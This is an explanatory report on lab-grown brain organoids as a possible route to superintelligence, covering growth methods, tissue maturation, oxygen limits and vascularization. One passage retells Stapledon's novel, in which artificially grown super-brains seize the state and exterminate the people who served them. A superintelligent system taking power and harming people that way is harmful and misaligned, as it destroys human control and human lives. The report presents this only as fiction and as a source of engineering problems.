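# Grown Brain Tissue as a Route to Superintelligence

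## The proposal and the biology behind it

Grown brain tissue is living tissue that researchers produce in a laboratory from stem cells, which can divide and turn into specialised cells such as those of skin, muscle or brain. Most laboratories that grow it study how the human brain develops and what goes wrong in disease. A smaller number connect the tissue to electronics and train it on simple tasks. A few writers have proposed growing so much of it, or joining it so closely to a living brain, that the result would be a superintelligence, a system that thinks far better than any human. Most writing on superintelligence concerns digital computers. The case for a biological route starts from the fact that about 1.4 kg of brain tissue, suitably arranged, already produces human thought. A larger or better-connected amount might produce something more.

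The proposal comes in three forms, which differ mainly in where the tissue sits. In the free-standing form, no person is part of the machine. The tissue lives in a tank, pumps keep it alive, and electrodes carry information in and out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had something like this in mind in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) when he mentioned "cultured cortical tissue" as one thing a superintelligence might consist of, though the rest of the paper's argument is about computers.

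The other forms start from a living person. Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, sketches both. One is a vat link, in which neurons grown in a vessel outside the body are connected to someone's brain through electrodes, so the skull no longer limits the amount of tissue. The other is a graft, in which surgeons place more than 100 million grown neurons inside the skull and hope that they form useful connections with the cells already there. A hundred million is only about a tenth of one per cent of the neurons a person already has. Benson-Tilsen prefers germline engineering (choosing or editing the genes from which a child grows) to both methods.

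A free-standing brain would have to learn everything from scratch. Tissue added to a person's brain could in principle draw on the language, knowledge and purposes that person already has, but only if the connection works.

### Neurons, wiring and glia

A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. Its short branches collect signals from other cells, and when enough of them arrive close together, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its output fibre, the axon. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the pulse usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A neuron in the cortex receives input through around 10,000 synapses and connects to around 1,000 cells, according to Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023) in *Organoid intelligence (OI)*. Much of learning consists of forming new synapses, losing old ones, and strengthening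 or weakening the rest.

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and in humans it handles much of perception, language and planning. It holds only about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of the others are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for helping to coordinate movement.

White matter lies below the cortex and consists of bundles of axons running between distant regions, with a fatty coating called myelin that makes their signals travel faster. It takes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and about half of a human's, according to Benson-Tilsen, who infers that fast long-distance communication must matter a good deal to thinking because the body devotes so many resources to maintaining it. This complicates any attempt to enlarge a brain, since a large part of the extra volume may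 have to be white matter.

The brain also contains roughly as many other cells as neurons, and most of these are glia. Some glia produce myelin, some remove unneeded synapses, and others regulate the chemistry around the neurons. A mass of neurons alone would therefore lack some of the cells that enable a brain to learn.

Most human brain tissue grown in labs now comes from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells, often from skin, that researchers have reset to an early, unspecialised state. With the right chemical signals, these cells become neurons and glia. If they grow as a small ball instead of a flat layer, they partly organise themselves into a brain organoid, a clump of tissue from a fraction of a millimetre to a few millimetres across. An assembloid is two or more organoids of different kinds, fused so that their cells connect.

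### From Bernal to organoid intelligence

The idea is much older than the technique. In *The World, The Flesh and The Devil*, the physicist Bernal (1929) imagined people leaving their bodies behind after an ordinary life of sixty to a hundred and twenty years. The brain would sit in a short rigid cylinder, bathed in fluid, while an artificial heart, lung and digestive system supplied it with blood. Its nerves would run to instruments and mechanical limbs. Bernal reasoned that if surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could also connect it, by wire or radio, to a cell in another person's brain. He expected people who stayed connected to merge into compound minds. He thought the members would keep some individuality because the cells within each brain would be more densely connected to each other than to cells in other brains. That point still applies to any plan for joining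 two pieces of tissue with a limited number of wires.

Grown tissue appears only near the end of Bernal's sequence. He expected people to manufacture living material and gradually transfer to it the brain functions he considered inferior, including memory. This is close to the vat link, in that it starts with a person and adds grown tissue. Bernal asked readers to take the whole account as a fable.

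The fullest early treatment of the free-standing form came a year later, in fiction. *Man Remakes Himself*, a chapter of Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930), describes a future human species that tries to build a super-brain from a fertilised egg. They suppress the growth of the body and stimulate the cerebral hemispheres until they have a brain twelve feet across, with an electric pump for a heart and a chemical factory for digestion. The brain begins to suffer pain and mental derangement in its second year and dies insane after four years, from its own weight and faults in its blood chemistry.

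The second design, four hundred years later in the story, abandons the brain's natural shape. The builders induce the growing cells to spread into pigeonholes in a heated concrete turret some forty feet wide, where tubes bring blood to every compartment. This brain needs eight years to reach the mentality of a newborn and nearly fifty to match a bright adolescent, but then it surpasses everyone. It takes over the state and orders the construction of thousands more like itself, and the brains eventually wipe out nearly all the people who served them. Even so, they make no progress on the deepest questions and conclude that "something more than mere bulk of brain was needed".

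Stapledon worked through the engineering more carefully than many later enthusiasts, although his novel is not evidence about real tissue. The problems his builders faced (blood supply, blood chemistry, slow education and the doubtful value of size) are real ones for anybody who tries to enlarge grown tissue today.

Bernal and Stapledon had no way to grow human brain tissue. By 2023 researchers had induced pluripotent stem cells and organoids, and Smirnova and colleagues based a research programme on them, which they named organoid intelligence. Their design centres on an organoid inside a flexible shell of electrodes, with fine channels that bring it nutrients and remove waste. The organoid receives electrical and chemical signals, perhaps along with signals from another organoid grown to resemble a retina. Software interprets the organoid's activity, and the system feeds the results back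 to it so that it can learn.

They aimed to grow organoids of about 10 million neural cells. The ones their group was growing at the time had fewer than 100,000 cells and measured less than half a millimetre across, so the plan called for at least a hundredfold increase in cells. They estimated that one of these existing organoids was a 3-millionth the size of a human brain and could "theoretically" store 800 megabytes. The storage figure seems to come from dividing a popular estimate for the whole brain, 2,500 terabytes, by 3 million. It deserves little weight, because there is no reason to expect a small clump of immature tissue to hold its proportional share of a brain's memory.

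Smirnova and colleagues suggested that biological computing could become faster and more powerful than silicon, use far less energy, and keep learning while it worked. They also expected it to help research on dementia and autism. They did not propose a superhuman mind. They wrote that the programme does not aim to recreate human consciousness, and that they used words such as "cognition" and "intelligence" for the basic functions underlying those human abilities. When they published, they knew of no relevant work that had used organoids as learning systems, so they were presenting a plan rather than results. Several of them also had patents, shares or jobs connected with companies in the field. This is common in biotechnology, but it is a reason to read the more hopeful passages with care.

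### How large today's organoids are

The table compares ten million cells with the nervous systems of humans and other animals. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps every neuron in the brain of an adult fruit fly and gives figures for smaller nervous systems that other groups had already mapped. The human synapse count comes from *Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025). The mouse figure is the commonly cited estimate.

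| Brain or tissue | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | about 10,000 |
| Fruit fly larva | about 3,000 | about 500,000 |
| Johns Hopkins organoid, 2023 | under 100,000 cells of all kinds | unknown |
| Adult fruit fly | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Organoid intelligence target | about 10 million neural cells | unknown |
| Mouse | about 70 million | – |
| Human | 61 to 99 billion | about 100 trillion |

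This report gives a range for the number of neurons in a human brain, although nearly everyone quotes 86 billion. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced that number to a study of just four male brains, which is enough only to place the average somewhere between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same counting technique, points to an average between 61 and 73 billion, and nobody has satisfactorily explained the difference. It hardly matters for this comparison, because on either estimate a human brain has at least 600,000 times as many neurons as the Johns Hopkins organoid had cells.

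Other groups had grown organoids 3 to 5 mm across by 2023. A ball 4 mm wide has about 500 times the volume of one half a millimetre wide, so it could well contain millions of cells, although those near the centre tend to starve. Today's larger organoids therefore probably fall between the fly and the mouse. The organoid intelligence target of 10 million cells falls in the same gap. Even if all of them were neurons, that would be about 70 times the fly's count and a seventh of the mouse's. A human foetus has passed all of these counts by twelve weeks, when the part of its brain that will become the neocortex already has about 3 billion cells, by Smirnova and colleagues' figures.

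The table ranks by size, but ability evidently also depends on where the neurons are and what they connect to. A fly, with 139,255 neurons, can see, walk, navigate, interact with other flies and form long-term memories. An organoid with a similar number of cells can do none of these things on its own. The fly has sense organs, a body and an inherited wiring plan with more than 8,400 distinct cell types. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, about three times the usual human figure, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum.

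Some researchers have therefore tried to grow more varied tissue. In *Multi‐Region Brain Organoids Integrating Cerebral, Mid‐Hindbrain, and Endothelial Systems*, Kshirsagar, Mnatsakanyan and colleagues (2025) grew three kinds of organoid separately, one resembling the forebrain, one the middle and rear of the brain, and one made of blood-vessel cells, and fused them on day 20. They compared gene activity in the fused tissue with that in human embryonic brains from about the fourth to the sixth week after conception, and found cells from the fused tissue in 80% of the combined cell groupings. This shows that many of the right kinds of cell are present, but not whether they form circuits that do what the corresponding parts of a brain do.

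### What would count as superintelligence

The proposal is for something far beyond human thinking, so even a human-scale brain would fall short of it. Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" at nearly everything, from social skill and wisdom to creativity in science, so being superhuman at one task is not enough. He also excluded companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

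In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom later distinguished three ways of being far more intelligent than a human. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises them. Grown tissue is much better suited to some of them than to others.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Grown tissue has little to offer here, because its neurons work no faster than those in a human brain, and adding more tissue doesn't speed them up. According to the guide, Bostrom says computer components can run about ten million times faster than neurons.

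A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and adding members or organising them better improves it. Bernal's compound minds are of this type. This is a difficulty for grown tissue, because the members must already be intellects. A thousand linked human brains might qualify, but a thousand linked organoids would only be tissue unless the linking itself turned them into a mind.

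A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do work that other animals cannot. Most hopes for a giant brain depend on the claim that more cortex, or more connections, would allow better thoughts and not just more of them. This claim has the least direct support, and Stapledon's brains failed on this point. If it is true, the slowness of neurons might matter less than it seems. Bostrom argued that each kind of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so a slow but profound biological mind could design fast machines.

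People who work on grown tissue mostly want something more limited. The organoid intelligence programme aims to build a useful biological computer, which could succeed by recognising patterns with little electricity and would not need a mind. Another goal is to make people somewhat smarter. Benson-Tilsen's version is at the ambitious end. He wants many people seven standard deviations above the average in mental ability, which he estimates is one person in a trillion, and he would stop there because he thinks going further adds risk for no necessary gain. Such people would probably be more able than anyone who has ever lived, but they might still not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In *SRG 4*, the reading group's discussion of biological enhancement, one participant pointed out that even a person well beyond the mathematician John von Neumann would lack the time and memory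 to become an expert in every field at once.

These goals also need different evidence. A dish of neurons that gets better at a video game is a reason to take the biological computer seriously, and a graft that restores movement after a stroke would be a reason to think added tissue can help a patient. Neither result would be much evidence about whether tissue a thousand times larger would think better than a human.

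## How brain tissue is grown and how mature it becomes

All three forms of the proposal need tissue that works at least roughly as cortex does. Nobody can build cortex cell by cell, so laboratories start with stem cells, add a few chemical signals, and rely on the cells to develop much as they would in an embryo. This works well for the first few months, but the tissue usually matures no further than the brain tissue of a foetus in mid-pregnancy. The Transmitter's *Human brain organoids come of age* (2026) reports that, thirteen years after the first human brain organoids, researchers are still working on the tissue's immaturity, its variation from one organoid to the next, and its lack of blood vessels.

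### From blood sample to organoid

Harvard's *Lab-grown brain ‘organoids’ set longevity record* describes how Paola Arlotta's laboratory grows brain organoids from a donor's blood. Researchers first reset the blood cells to stem cells, which carry the donor's DNA.

Kshirsagar and colleagues, the Johns Hopkins group that fused three kinds of organoid, published a detailed recipe for the next steps. They separate the stem cells and put 25,000 of them in a well with a non-stick surface, along with a drug that helps isolated cells survive. The cells stick together in a ball called an embryoid body. For the next five to seven days the researchers add two drugs that block chemical signals called TGF-beta and BMP. Without these signals, which would push many of the cells towards skin and other tissues, the cells become early nerve tissue. The researchers then withdraw the drugs and give the progenitors,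 the dividing cells that will produce neurons and glia, four or five days to multiply. On day 14 they embed each ball in a droplet of Matrigel, a protein gel that supports it from all sides, and move it to a liquid medium suited to long-term growth. They have to change the medium every day throughout these two weeks.

The progenitors arrange themselves into rosettes, which are rings of cells around a small cavity. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* compares rosettes to the lining of the neural tube, the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. Over the following months, the progenitors produce neurons of the cortex's deep layers and then of its upper layers, as well as astrocytes, a common type of glia. This sequence resembles the one in a foetus, and *Navigating Brain Organoid Maturation* describes it in forebrain organoids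 that researchers kept for 20 months.

When Lancaster and colleagues made the first of these organoids in 2013, they let the cells develop without steering them towards a particular brain region. These unguided organoids contain an uneven mixture of regions. Miller, Lloyd-Davies Sánchez and colleagues (2026) note that progenitors tend to become forebrain, so organoids commonly reproduce the front parts of the brain. Other laboratories developed guided methods, which add signals to push all the cells towards one region, such as the part of the forebrain that becomes cortex. Guided organoids are more predictable, but each resembles only one part of a brain. Most methods, guided or unguided, produce cells like those of second-trimester foetal cortex, according to *Old enough to be a model?*, a review of how mature such tissue gets.

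### Variation and failure

Two organoids grown from the same donor's cells with the same recipe can turn out differently, and some fail to form properly. van der Kroeg, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Human adherent cortical organoids in a multi-well format*, tried to reduce this variation by growing organoids flat. Their organoids stick to the bottom of a small well and measure 3 mm by 3 mm but only 0.2 mm thick, so nutrients reach the middle, where cells in thicker organoids often die. After 60 days, about 80% of the wells typically contained a single well-formed structure. Some later batches did worse, and success ranged from 40% to 90% across the times they checked. They also had to adjust the number of starting cells for each cell line, because progenitors from different lines and batches multiply at different rates.

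This simplified design was chosen partly for its reliability. Van der Kroeg and colleagues point out that more complex tissue has generally varied more. Kshirsagar and colleagues compared their fused organoids across cell lines and reported reproducibility of 82% for a marker of inhibitory neurons, but an average of 68% across all the markers they checked. They consider this reliable, and it may be for disease research, since a laboratory can average over many organoids.

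NIH, the US agency that funds much of the work, reports in *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) that Arlotta's group had already worked out how to produce cortical organoids with a consistent mix of cells. The arrangement of those cells may still vary between organoids.

Failure matters less for a machine made of many organoids than for a single large brain that takes years to grow, because the builder can grow spare organoids and throw the bad ones away but can't do the same with the large brain. Suppose a machine needs ten good organoids and each has an independent 80% chance of forming well. If the builder grows only ten, all of them will form well only about 11% of the time, so the builder would grow a few extra.

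### Joining regions together

Researchers fuse guided organoids into assembloids to combine more than one brain region. The cortex was a natural first target because its neurons come from two places. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, form in the upper part of the embryonic forebrain. Inhibitory neurons, which make others less likely to fire, form lower down and migrate into the cortex. *Midbrain organoids* describes how two groups built the earliest assembloids by fusing upper and lower forebrain organoids.

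*Applications of brain organoids in neurodevelopment and neurological diseases* describes an early experiment in which Bagley and colleagues placed the two kinds of tissue in a single droplet of gel, and inhibitory neurons migrated from the lower half to the upper half. Xiang and colleagues fused a cortical organoid with one resembling the thalamus, the relay through which most sensory signals reach the cortex, to model the axons that run between the two. These experiments show that separately grown regions can exchange cells and connections, but each assembloid reproduced only one link, and a real cortex is connected to many regions at once.

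In the three-part Johns Hopkins organoid, which includes blood-vessel cells, Kshirsagar and colleagues found that neurons fired more often and in more frequent bursts between day 35 and day 65. Certain hindbrain progenitors appeared only when blood-vessel cells were present, probably because those cells release signals that sustain them. It is less clear that joining the regions improved the organoid's overall activity, because differences between several kinds of organoid on a measure of network bursts were not statistically significant. The researchers analysed the tissue only up to about two months of age, and they acknowledge that it lacks complete vessel networks and the long-range axons that would let its regions work together.

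### Giving the cortex a front and a back

The cortex has distinct areas for movement, vision, language and other functions. Part of this division begins before birth, when signalling molecules called morphogens spread through the tissue and affect cells differently depending on how much reaches them. One of these, FGF8, diffuses from the front tip of the embryo's developing forebrain, as *FGF8-mediated gene regulation affects regional identity in human cerebral organoids* explains. An ordinary organoid lacks this layout and develops a patchwork of random regions, according to UC Irvine's *Lab-grown brain models gain a sense of place*.

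Momoko Watanabe's team at UC Irvine corrected this in 2026 with a fairly simple change to the method. Early in growth, they briefly exposed some organoids to FGF8 to make them resemble the front of the cortex, and others to BMP4 and CHIR-99021 to make them resemble the back. The Transmitter's *Polarized cortical organoids mimic brain’s regional layout* (2026) reports that the brief exposure was enough because the organoids then developed their own signalling centres. The team examined more than 200,000 cells and found patterns of gene activity that matched the front or back of foetal cortex in the second trimester.

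The method also detected a disease-related change in two proteins, SOX4 and SOX11, which normally appear at different levels in front and back tissue. This difference largely disappeared in organoids that modelled fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability. Other researchers have reported a similar reduction in donated brain tissue from autistic people. This makes it more likely that the front and back identities correspond to something real in human development.

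Still, each of these organoids resembles only the front or only the back of the cortex. Other groups are trying to create the whole front-to-back gradient in one organoid. *Distinct spatial patterning and transcriptomic landscapes of human neural organoids* (2026) describes a device that lets morphogens diffuse across an organoid from one side. In earlier work with FGF8, neurons acquired only part of the gene activity typical of a cortical area, and *FGF8 as Director of the Fronto-Temporal Cortical Patterning Orchestra* concludes that other mechanisms must be needed for the rest. Tissue resembling the back of the cortex has the beginnings of the right molecular identity for vision, but it has never received signals from an eye.

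### Five years in an incubator

Organoids may stay at the foetal stage because they cannot develop further, or because nobody has kept them healthy for long enough. The best evidence so far comes from Arlotta's laboratory, which kept several small batches in an isolated incubator for more than five years and published the results in August 2026. The previous record was 694 days. Each organoid was about the size of a peppercorn and contained more than a million cells, roughly a tenth of the organoid intelligence programme's target.

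The team examined 34 organoids at eight points between six months and five years, measuring which genes were active in individual cells. Data from earlier work brought the total to 110 organoids and nearly 425,000 cells. Cell types appeared in the same order as in a human brain. UMC Utrecht, where one of the study's two lead researchers now works, reports in *Brain organoids survive and mature for over 5 years* that after about a year the organoids also had features that normally emerge only after birth.

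More striking evidence came from methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA. The pattern of tags changes in a regular way as brain tissue develops, so a statistical model trained on human cortex can estimate a sample's age. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that these models reliably predicted the organoids' approximate age, even though the organoids had never been inside a brain.

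However, the organoids began to lose neuronal signals at about one year, and the decline continued with age. In a separate experiment, the team moved 70-day-old organoids to a medium with less glucose, salt levels closer to those in the body and a more stable supply of the nutrient glutamine. After a year, neurons were firing in strong bursts in every organoid that the team had moved, but in none of those that stayed in the old medium. The team recorded this network activity for up to two years, whereas the five-year figure applies to survival and molecular ageing.

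Alysson Muotri, an organoid researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who co-founded a company in the field, was relieved by the results but wanted another check that uses protein counts as the measure of age. Most of the evidence on gene activity comes from RNA, the working copies that cells make of their genes, and RNA levels do not always match the amount of protein.

### A clock inside the cells

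An organoid could age on schedule because each cell times its own development, or because the surrounding tissue controls the timing. To test which explanation is right, Arlotta's team mixed progenitors from nine-month-old organoids with progenitors from 15-day-old organoids. If the surrounding tissue controlled the timing, the older progenitors should have restarted development from the beginning.

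The old cells did start producing neurons again, possibly in response to signals from the young cells. But they skipped the early types, and within two weeks they made types that normally appear at around two months. So their new surroundings seem to have affected whether they made neurons, but not which types, which depended on their history. This is good evidence that a clock inside the cells controls at least the order in which they produce new types. It is weaker evidence about later maturation, such as the slow refinement of circuits in childhood, which the mixing experiment did not test.

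A study of mouse organoids published a month later, however, found that the descendants of individual stem cells did not keep to the orderly progression seen in an embryo, even though the organoids contained many of the right cell types. The Transmitter's *Hasty stem cells highlight limits with cortical organoids* (2026) reports that some stem cells produced neurons too early. An organoid can therefore appear on schedule on average while many of its cells are early or late. That might matter a good deal for wiring, because when a cortical neuron forms helps determine which layer it joins. The mouse result may not apply to human tissue, and the researchers plan to repeat the work with human cells, according to Live Science's *Scientists just discovered a big limitation in lab-grown minibrains*.

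### Why an adult-like brain would take years

A human brain takes about twenty years to mature. If grown tissue develops on the same schedule, a builder who wants the equivalent of an adult brain has to wait that long to find out whether a design works. Extra incubators would let the builder test more designs at once, but would not make any of them mature sooner. Even if the builder judged each design after five years, four successive rounds of improvement would take twenty years.

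The proposal may need less than twenty years, because a five-year-old child can already talk, plan and learn quickly, and grown tissue with those abilities would be extraordinary. Time seems to be necessary for tissue to mature, but it clearly isn't sufficient. The Harvard organoids reached the molecular age of a young child's cortex without any sign of a child's abilities, having spent the whole time in an incubator with nothing to see or do.

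Some of the delay may be avoidable. The organoids in the better medium had more neurons and more mature synapses than others of the same age, so some of the apparent immaturity of ordinary organoids is probably poor health, which can be fixed without adding years of growth. Speeding up development itself is harder. Researchers can make cells show signs of age with progerin, the abnormal protein behind a disease of premature ageing, but it is unclear whether this mimics natural ageing. Ageing the cells may also be the wrong goal for a builder, who needs fully developed tissue rather than worn tissue. Arlotta raised a more basic worry about acceleration, asking, "Would you get the same brain or a different brain with different features?"

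The mixing experiment suggests another shortcut, and Arlotta's team hopes to use it to reach later stages sooner. On the figures above, the old progenitors saved about six weeks after a wait of nine months, which isn't worthwhile if every batch needs its own wait. The method would be much more useful if laboratories could multiply and store the old cells, so that cells aged once could supply many later batches. Even then, laboratories would get only later types of neuron, and the connections needed for a mature network would still have to form.

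This is a serious obstacle to any plan that depends on improving a grown mind through repeated trials. It matters much less for the more modest aim of a useful biological computer, for which foetal-like tissue might be good enough.

### What a grown cortex still lacks

A real cortex has six layers, and a neuron's layer strongly influences what it connects to. In the flat organoids of van der Kroeg and colleagues, deep-layer and upper-layer neurons began to separate within eight weeks, but some remained mixed and some had markers of both layers. Free-floating organoids tend to have better layering, but UMC Utrecht still lists cortical layering among the features the field has yet to complete. An article on assembloids in The Transmitter attributes the difficulty to the lack of physical support, blood vessels and other cues, and adds that neurons in a dish rarely reach their natural size or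 electrical properties. They mature more fully after transplantation into young animals.

Organoids are further from reproducing the brain's long-range wiring. Giandomenico and colleagues (2019) grew organoid tissue at the boundary between air and liquid and obtained diverse nerve tracts with functional output, according to *Stem cell derived neural organoid approaches for neurological diseases*. Axons can evidently form bundles without a whole brain. But in a person, these bundles run many centimetres between regions that develop together, and an organoid a few millimetres wide has no distant regions to connect.

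Laboratories have also produced some myelin. Van der Kroeg and colleagues saw myelin-producing cells after about four months and the first wrapping of axons at five, though myelination varied more than the rest of the process. Myelin matters mainly over long distances, so it adds little in tissue 3 mm across. Its appearance is encouraging mainly because a larger structure would need it.

The cells in that experiment also needed a steady supply of T3, a hormone that the thyroid gland provides in the body, so the researchers added it to the medium. A developing brain receives many such signals from the rest of the body, and anyone growing brain tissue in a tank has to identify the important ones and provide them at the right times.

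A developing brain also receives signals from the senses. Cottier reports in *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* that Arlotta thinks organoids can mature only so far without blood vessels, large-scale architecture and sensory input, all of which drive normal development. This is a difficulty for the simplest version of a free-standing brain, in which someone grows the tissue first and connects it to the world afterwards, because the tissue would develop without the sensory input that normally helps shape its circuits. The Harvard researchers now want to find out how stimulation, for example with light, affects maturation while the tissue is still growing.

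## Keeping thick tissue alive

A brain organoid has no blood supply, which limits its size and maturity. Oxygen and nutrients have to diffuse in from the surrounding liquid, and the outer cells consume much of the supply on the way. Once an organoid passes a certain size, too little reaches the middle and the cells there die. *Air–liquid interface–centered oxygen engineering in human brain organoids* describes the usual result as a living outer region, a zone short of oxygen beneath it, and a dead core.

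Oxygen generally runs out before food does, because the liquid contains far more dissolved glucose than oxygen. *Mathematical Models of Organoid Cultures* reports that McMurtrey modelled both in brain organoids and found oxygen to be the tighter limit. Gut-like organoids are hollow and so are unlikely to develop dead cores, according to *Allometric Scaling of physiologically-relevant organoids*, but brain organoids are mostly solid.

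### How far oxygen can travel

A short calculation gives the size limit for a solid ball of tissue in well-stirred liquid, assuming that every part of the tissue uses oxygen at the same constant rate, Q. The oxygen concentration at the surface is C, and the diffusion coefficient, D, measures how readily oxygen moves through the tissue.

Now picture a smaller sphere of radius r inside the ball. If oxygen levels are steady, the oxygen entering this sphere must equal what the tissue inside it uses. The sphere has a volume of 4πr³/3 and a surface of 4πr², so each unit of surface has to let in Qr/3. Diffusion delivers D times the slope of the oxygen concentration, so the slope at that depth must be Qr/3D. Adding up the slope from the centre to the surface of a ball of radius R gives a total drop in oxygen of QR²/6D. The ball is as large as it can be when this drop uses up all the oxygen available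 at the surface:

maximum radius = √(6 × D × C ÷ Q)

*On the shape of the radiation survival curve in tumor spheroids* uses the same formula for balls of cancer cells, with a diffusion coefficient of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ square metres per second and a surface oxygen pressure of about 150 Torr for liquid in contact with air. At body temperature, that pressure corresponds to roughly 0.2 moles of oxygen per cubic metre. The standard textbook figure for oxygen use in an adult human brain is 3.5 ml per 100 g per minute, or about 0.026 moles per cubic metre per second. These numbers give a maximum radius of 0.3 mm, so a ball of adult-like brain tissue could be about 0.6 mm wide. The Allen Institute's *How to feed mini organs* gives a similar working limit of less than half a millimetre for organoids in general.

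The limit is hard to raise because it depends on a square root. Doubling the width of the ball requires four times as much oxygen at the surface, or tissue that uses a quarter as much oxygen.

### Why larger organoids survive

Laboratories routinely grow brain organoids much wider than 0.6 mm. *Regional specification and complementation with non-neuroectodermal cells in human brain organoids* reports that they can reach 4 mm in about two months, then stop growing but live for around a year. The Harvard organoids that lived for five years were the size of peppercorns.

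Part of the explanation is that immature tissue uses less oxygen. An adult brain uses much of its energy for electrical signalling, which young neurons do little of. McMurtrey's models used metabolic rates from the lower end of the reported range. The table applies the formula to tissue with different rates of oxygen use, and shows how many balls of each size would match the volume of a human brain, about 1.35 litres.

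| Oxygen use compared with adult brain | Maximum width | Number with the volume of a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.6 mm | about 12 million |
| One-tenth | 1.9 mm | about 360,000 |
| One forty-third | 4 mm | about 40,000 |

Low oxygen use probably isn't the whole explanation, because the rate in the last row, one forty-third of the adult rate, seems low even for foetal tissue. Organoids also contain fluid-filled cavities and loosely packed areas, and some laboratories give them extra oxygen. Many of the larger ones are not alive all the way through, so width is a poor guide to how much living tissue an organoid contains. If a 4 mm ball used oxygen at the adult rate, only the outermost 0.2 mm or so would survive, which is about a quarter of its volume.

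The flat organoids of van der Kroeg and colleagues mostly avoid this problem. They were 0.2 mm thick, close to the maximum of about 0.18 mm that the same reasoning gives, at the adult rate, for a layer that takes in oxygen from one side.

Neurons fire more as they mature, so they should need more oxygen. An organoid just small enough to survive at the foetal stage would therefore become too big for its oxygen supply as it matured, even if it did not grow.

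A tank could probably keep a brain's worth of tissue alive as 12 million tiny balls, with liquid flowing through the gaps between them. But when spheres are packed at random, the gaps take up about a third of the space, and axons would have to cross them to connect the balls into one network. Without those connections, the tissue would not function as a brain.

### Stirring, extra oxygen and slicing

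The easiest remedies improve the supply at the surface. Many laboratories keep organoids on a shaking platform or in a spinning reactor so that fresh liquid constantly reaches the tissue. This keeps C in the formula near its maximum but leaves the other terms unchanged. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* notes that cells deep inside still die despite this.

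*Cerebral Organoids* is more favourable. It reports that most protocols of this kind can produce electrically active organoids 5 or 6 mm wide with almost no dead zones, but that neurons in mature organoids occur only near the surface. Some groups prefer still dishes because a reactor's blades can damage the tissue.

Extra oxygen also helps, but the maximum width grows only with the square root of C. Replacing the ordinary air above the liquid with gas that is 40% oxygen roughly doubles C, which makes the maximum width about 1.4 times larger. Pure oxygen would slightly more than double the width, but that much oxygen is toxic to many cells.

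Researchers can get around the limit by cutting an organoid into slices thin enough for oxygen to cross and then growing the slices. Cells from the former core survive, but repeated cutting damages the tissue's three-dimensional structure. That damage is tolerable in a disease experiment, but in a large brain every cut would sever the axons that cross it. A builder could instead grow the brain as a thin sheet with liquid on both sides. At the adult rate of oxygen use, however, a sheet with the volume of a human brain would cover nearly 4 square metres, and signals between its far ends would have to travel a long way.

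### Getting vessels to form

A living brain avoids the problem because most of its neurons are within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary, the finest kind of blood vessel. Researchers have tried several ways of making organoids grow similar vessels.

The most direct approach is to add endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, and let them organise themselves. *Vascularized human cortical organoids (vOrganoids) model cortical development in vivo* (2020) describes organoids with a vascular structure that lasted more than 200 days.

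In *Cerebral Organoids with Integrated Endothelial Networks Emulate the Neurovascular Unit* (2025), Fumadó Navarro, Crilly and colleagues used the same approach at the University of Galway. On day 8, they enclosed each organoid in a droplet of gel containing 50,000 endothelial cells from human brain vessels. They also added VEGF, a protein that stimulates vessel growth. As the gel broke down, the cells formed networks on and inside the organoid, and some of the organoid's own endothelial cells joined them. By day 40, the proportion of dying cells was just over a third of that in ordinary organoids. Dying cells were concentrated in the dense core of the ordinary organoids but spread more evenly through the treated ones.

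This is a useful improvement, but the treated organoids were no larger than the ordinary ones at day 40, when the experiment ended. The vessel networks lay mostly near the edges and did not enter the areas where stem cells were producing neurons. The ordinary organoids also grew in a different medium without added VEGF, so the vessels may not be the only reason for the better survival.

Another method turns some of the organoid's own cells into endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. In-Hyun Park's team at Yale did this in 2019 with ETV2, a gene that directs cells to become endothelial, according to Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research. They put a switchable copy of the gene into 20% of the starting stem cells and turned it on after 18 days. By one month the organoids contained tubes. These organoids grew slowly at first, but by two months they had caught up with the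 untreated ones, which had stopped growing at about 4 mm. After four months, 40% of the cells in the untreated organoids were dead, while the organoids with tubes had almost no dying cells.

The neurons also seemed more mature. Their gene activity resembled that of a foetus at 16 to 19 weeks, compared with 10 to 12 weeks in the untreated organoids. After three months almost half of them fired in bursts, while nearly all those in the untreated organoids were silent. So vessel cells may help with the immaturity described in the previous section as well as survival. *Expanding Genetic Code to Generate Human Brain Organoids* describes a newer version of the method that controls ETV2 more precisely and also produces cells resembling microglia, the brain's resident immune cells.

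Researchers can also grow vessel organoids separately and then fuse them with brain organoids, because the signals that produce vessels tend to interfere with those that produce brain tissue. Sun, Ju and colleagues used this method in *Generation of vascularized brain organoids to study neurovascular interactions* (2022) and obtained a network of vessels, along with microglia that could engulf synapses.

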